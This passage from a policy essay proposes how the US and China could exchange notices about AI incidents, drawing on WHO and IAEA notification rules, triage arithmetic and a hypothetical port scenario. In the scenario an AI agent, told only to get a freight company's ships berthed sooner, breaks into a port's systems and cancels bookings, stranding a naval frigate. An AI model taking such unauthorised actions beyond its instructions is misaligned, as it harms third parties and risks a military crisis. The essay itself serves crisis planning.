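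The serial numbers help officers deal with contradictory notices. In a fast-moving incident, the second notice will often correct the first, and messages on different lines may arrive out of order. An officer who has notices 2 and 4 knows that 4 is newer and that 3 is missing. Officials also need to be able to split one incident number into several. If someone had filed the November outages as a single incident, the shared number would have implied a common cause, which investigators didn't find.

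Finally, the first notice should not have to name a cause. OpenAI had intended to give Australian agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and later said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's post on the June intrusion. In OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company also apologised for how it had responded. Its wish to get the facts right first was understandable, and governments will feel it more strongly when the reader is a rival. The first notice should therefore ask for very little:

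- the incident number and the time
- what has stopped working or been entered, and where
- whether it is still going on
- whom to call, at any hour
- the cause, if known

A sender can fill this in within minutes. It also gives the sender no reason to guess the cause, and a wrong guess is hard to take back.

### The health and nuclear agencies' answer

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have had to share incidents in this way for decades. The WHO receives notices of dangerous outbreaks and the IAEA receives notices of nuclear accidents, but a release of radiation that makes people ill concerns both.

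On the health side, the International Health Regulations of 2005 require each country to name a national focal point that the WHO can reach at all times. When something unusual happens, officials ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

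If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. None of the questions is about the cause. The regulations also require information about unexpected health events "irrespective of origin or source", so a country can't wait until it knows whether a germ, a chemical or radiation caused the event. If the notice falls within the IAEA's field, the WHO must tell the IAEA immediately.

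The nuclear rules work in the other direction. Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, a country must report a radioactive release that could matter to its neighbours. It must tell the IAEA, and it can tell the neighbours directly or through the agency. The IAEA must then inform other states and the relevant international organisations. The WHO is also a party to the convention. The first report covers the time, place and nature of the accident. Further details include the "assumed or established" cause, but countries have to supply only what they know at the time, and they add to it later. A joint plan sets out how the organisations work together in a radiation emergency.

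So a country that picks the less suitable organisation still gets its warning to the other one. The receivers must forward it, and they know each other's work much better than a frightened provincial official does. Washington and Beijing could copy this without setting up an international body. Each would instruct its AI contact, its CERT and its military duty officers to pass on any notice that belongs elsewhere, and would tell the other side that it had given this instruction.

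An accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987 shows why it's useful for a warning not to depend on a diagnosis. Scavengers took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine and handed around the glowing caesium inside. People who fell ill went to hospitals, where doctors at first suspected other causes, including tropical disease. It took about two weeks for a physicist with a radiation detector to find the real cause. The victims had sought help based on their symptoms, much as a port or a hospital will call whoever normally repairs its computers when an AI agent gets into them.

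The precedent has limits, because a civilian regulator and an army may have several reasons to hide an accident from each other, unlike the WHO and the IAEA, which have little reason to. Forwarding rules also cannot help when the country responsible does not report the accident. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air, but no government ever admitted to releasing it.

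### An illustration: when does triage save time?

Someone at the intake point could spend a few minutes deciding where a warning belongs before sending it on. This triage delays every warning slightly, but it saves some from a much longer delay caused by going to the wrong place first. The figures that follow are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

Let *t* be the minutes that triage takes, *p* the chance that a warning would otherwise go to the wrong office, and *d* the delay in minutes when it does. Without triage, misrouting costs *p* × *d* minutes on average. If triage always picks the right office, it saves time when

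*t* < *p* × *d*

If a warning has a 30% chance of being misrouted, and misrouting delays it by 120 minutes, the average loss is 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes. Triage is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. A ten-minute check would be worthwhile even if only about one warning in twelve were misrouted.

Triage will sometimes be wrong too. If it cuts the chance of misrouting from 30% to 10%, it saves an average of 0.2 × 120 = 24 minutes, so the limit on triage time falls from 36 minutes to 24. But real detours can last much longer than two hours. The Medicare warning spent nine days inside the Australian government. If bad routing caused even one of those days, the same 30% chance of misrouting would justify more than seven hours of triage.

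But the average is a poor guide for the most urgent cases. If a drone will reach a destroyer in eight minutes, a ten-minute check is useless, however much time such checks save over a year. The office can instead send everyone a brief first notice at once, then do the triage to decide who leads. This will wake a few officers unnecessarily. If that happens every week, they will stop reading the notices carefully, so the threshold for sending one still matters.

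### A day at a port

Suppose a commercial port in a third country refuels Chinese naval ships. One night an AI agent gets into the computers that assign berths, tugs and fuel. It cancels the night's bookings, so a Chinese frigate can neither refuel nor leave. The agent's logins come from servers in the United States. Nobody knows whether the agent is doing what its owner wanted, has gone beyond its instructions or has been stolen.

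**In hour 1**, the frigate's captain reports that the port has stopped working and that the trouble comes from American addresses. The port's technicians call their national CERT, which asks its American counterpart to trace the servers.

**Hour 3.** An American AI company confirms that the model is its own but can't yet say who is running it. Washington now knows enough to send a first notice.

**Hour 5.** The company shuts down the account, and the agent stops.

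**Hour 9.** The logs show that a freight company had told the agent to get its ships berthed sooner. Nobody had mentioned the frigate.

**Hour 24.** The port is working again, and the American company has found no other copies of the agent.

The next table shows how the warning might travel under each arrangement. The timings are guesses, and fairly generous ones.

| Hour | Separate AI channel | Existing links | AI channel with copies to a military line |
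|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing to send yet | The port's CERT asks the American CERT for help | The same request, which now gets an incident number |
| 3 | Washington notifies China's foreign ministry, which tells the internet regulator | The Pentagon asks for a call to the Chinese defence ministry | One notice goes to the foreign ministry, with a short copy to the Chinese military and the cause left blank |
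| 5 | The Chinese regulator learns that the agent has stopped, but the fleet hasn't heard | Technicians know that the agent has stopped, but the fleet hasn't heard | A second notice tells the regulator and the fleet |
| 9 | The Chinese military gets an explanation secondhand | The Pentagon may still be waiting for its call, given the 48-hour procedure | A third notice gives the cause |
| 24 | Engineers exchange a fuller account | Diplomats deliver an explanation through the embassy | Engineers exchange the account, and both sides close the number |

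The company stops the agent at hour 5 in every column. The arrangements change what the Chinese navy believes in the meantime. With only a separate AI channel, the right engineers are soon in touch, but the fleet keeps acting on its captain's first report for most of the day. With the existing links, the CERTs are good at finding the company and do so quickly, but there is no quick way to get an explanation to the people with weapons.

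Conflicting messages are most likely around hour 4. A Pentagon spokesman might tell reporters that no American forces were involved, while the AI company posts a statement that its model was. Both statements would be true, but officials in Beijing could see them as a failed cover story, especially if they gave different times. The combined arrangement can't stop a company from posting, but the lead office can send a notice explaining how the two statements are consistent.

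The first notice should say only that the cause is unknown and that Washington is looking into it. American officials will badly want to say at hour 3 that the United States didn't do this, but the duty officer can't know that. Someone would have to ask the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and an agency running a secret operation might not tell the duty officer the truth. A denial that proved false would damage the channel more than a slow answer would.

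Beijing may also decide at hour 4 that the agent was an American weapon, a subject the proposed separate channel excludes. In the combined arrangement, the discussion would move to the military line under the same number, and the engineers could keep sending logs.

The combined column looks best partly because it assumes that the Chinese military would accept short written notices without first agreeing to a call, an arrangement that doesn't exist yet. Without it, Washington would have to hope that the Chinese foreign ministry told the navy, and the combined column would look much like the first.

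All three arrangements also leave out the country that owns the port. Its technicians noticed the agent first and probably know the most about the damage, but their government is on neither the AI channel nor the military line. Washington would have to write to that government separately, through its CERT or its contact in the UN directory. Without that warning, the host government might spend the morning investigating the incident as a Chinese frigate's refusal to leave.
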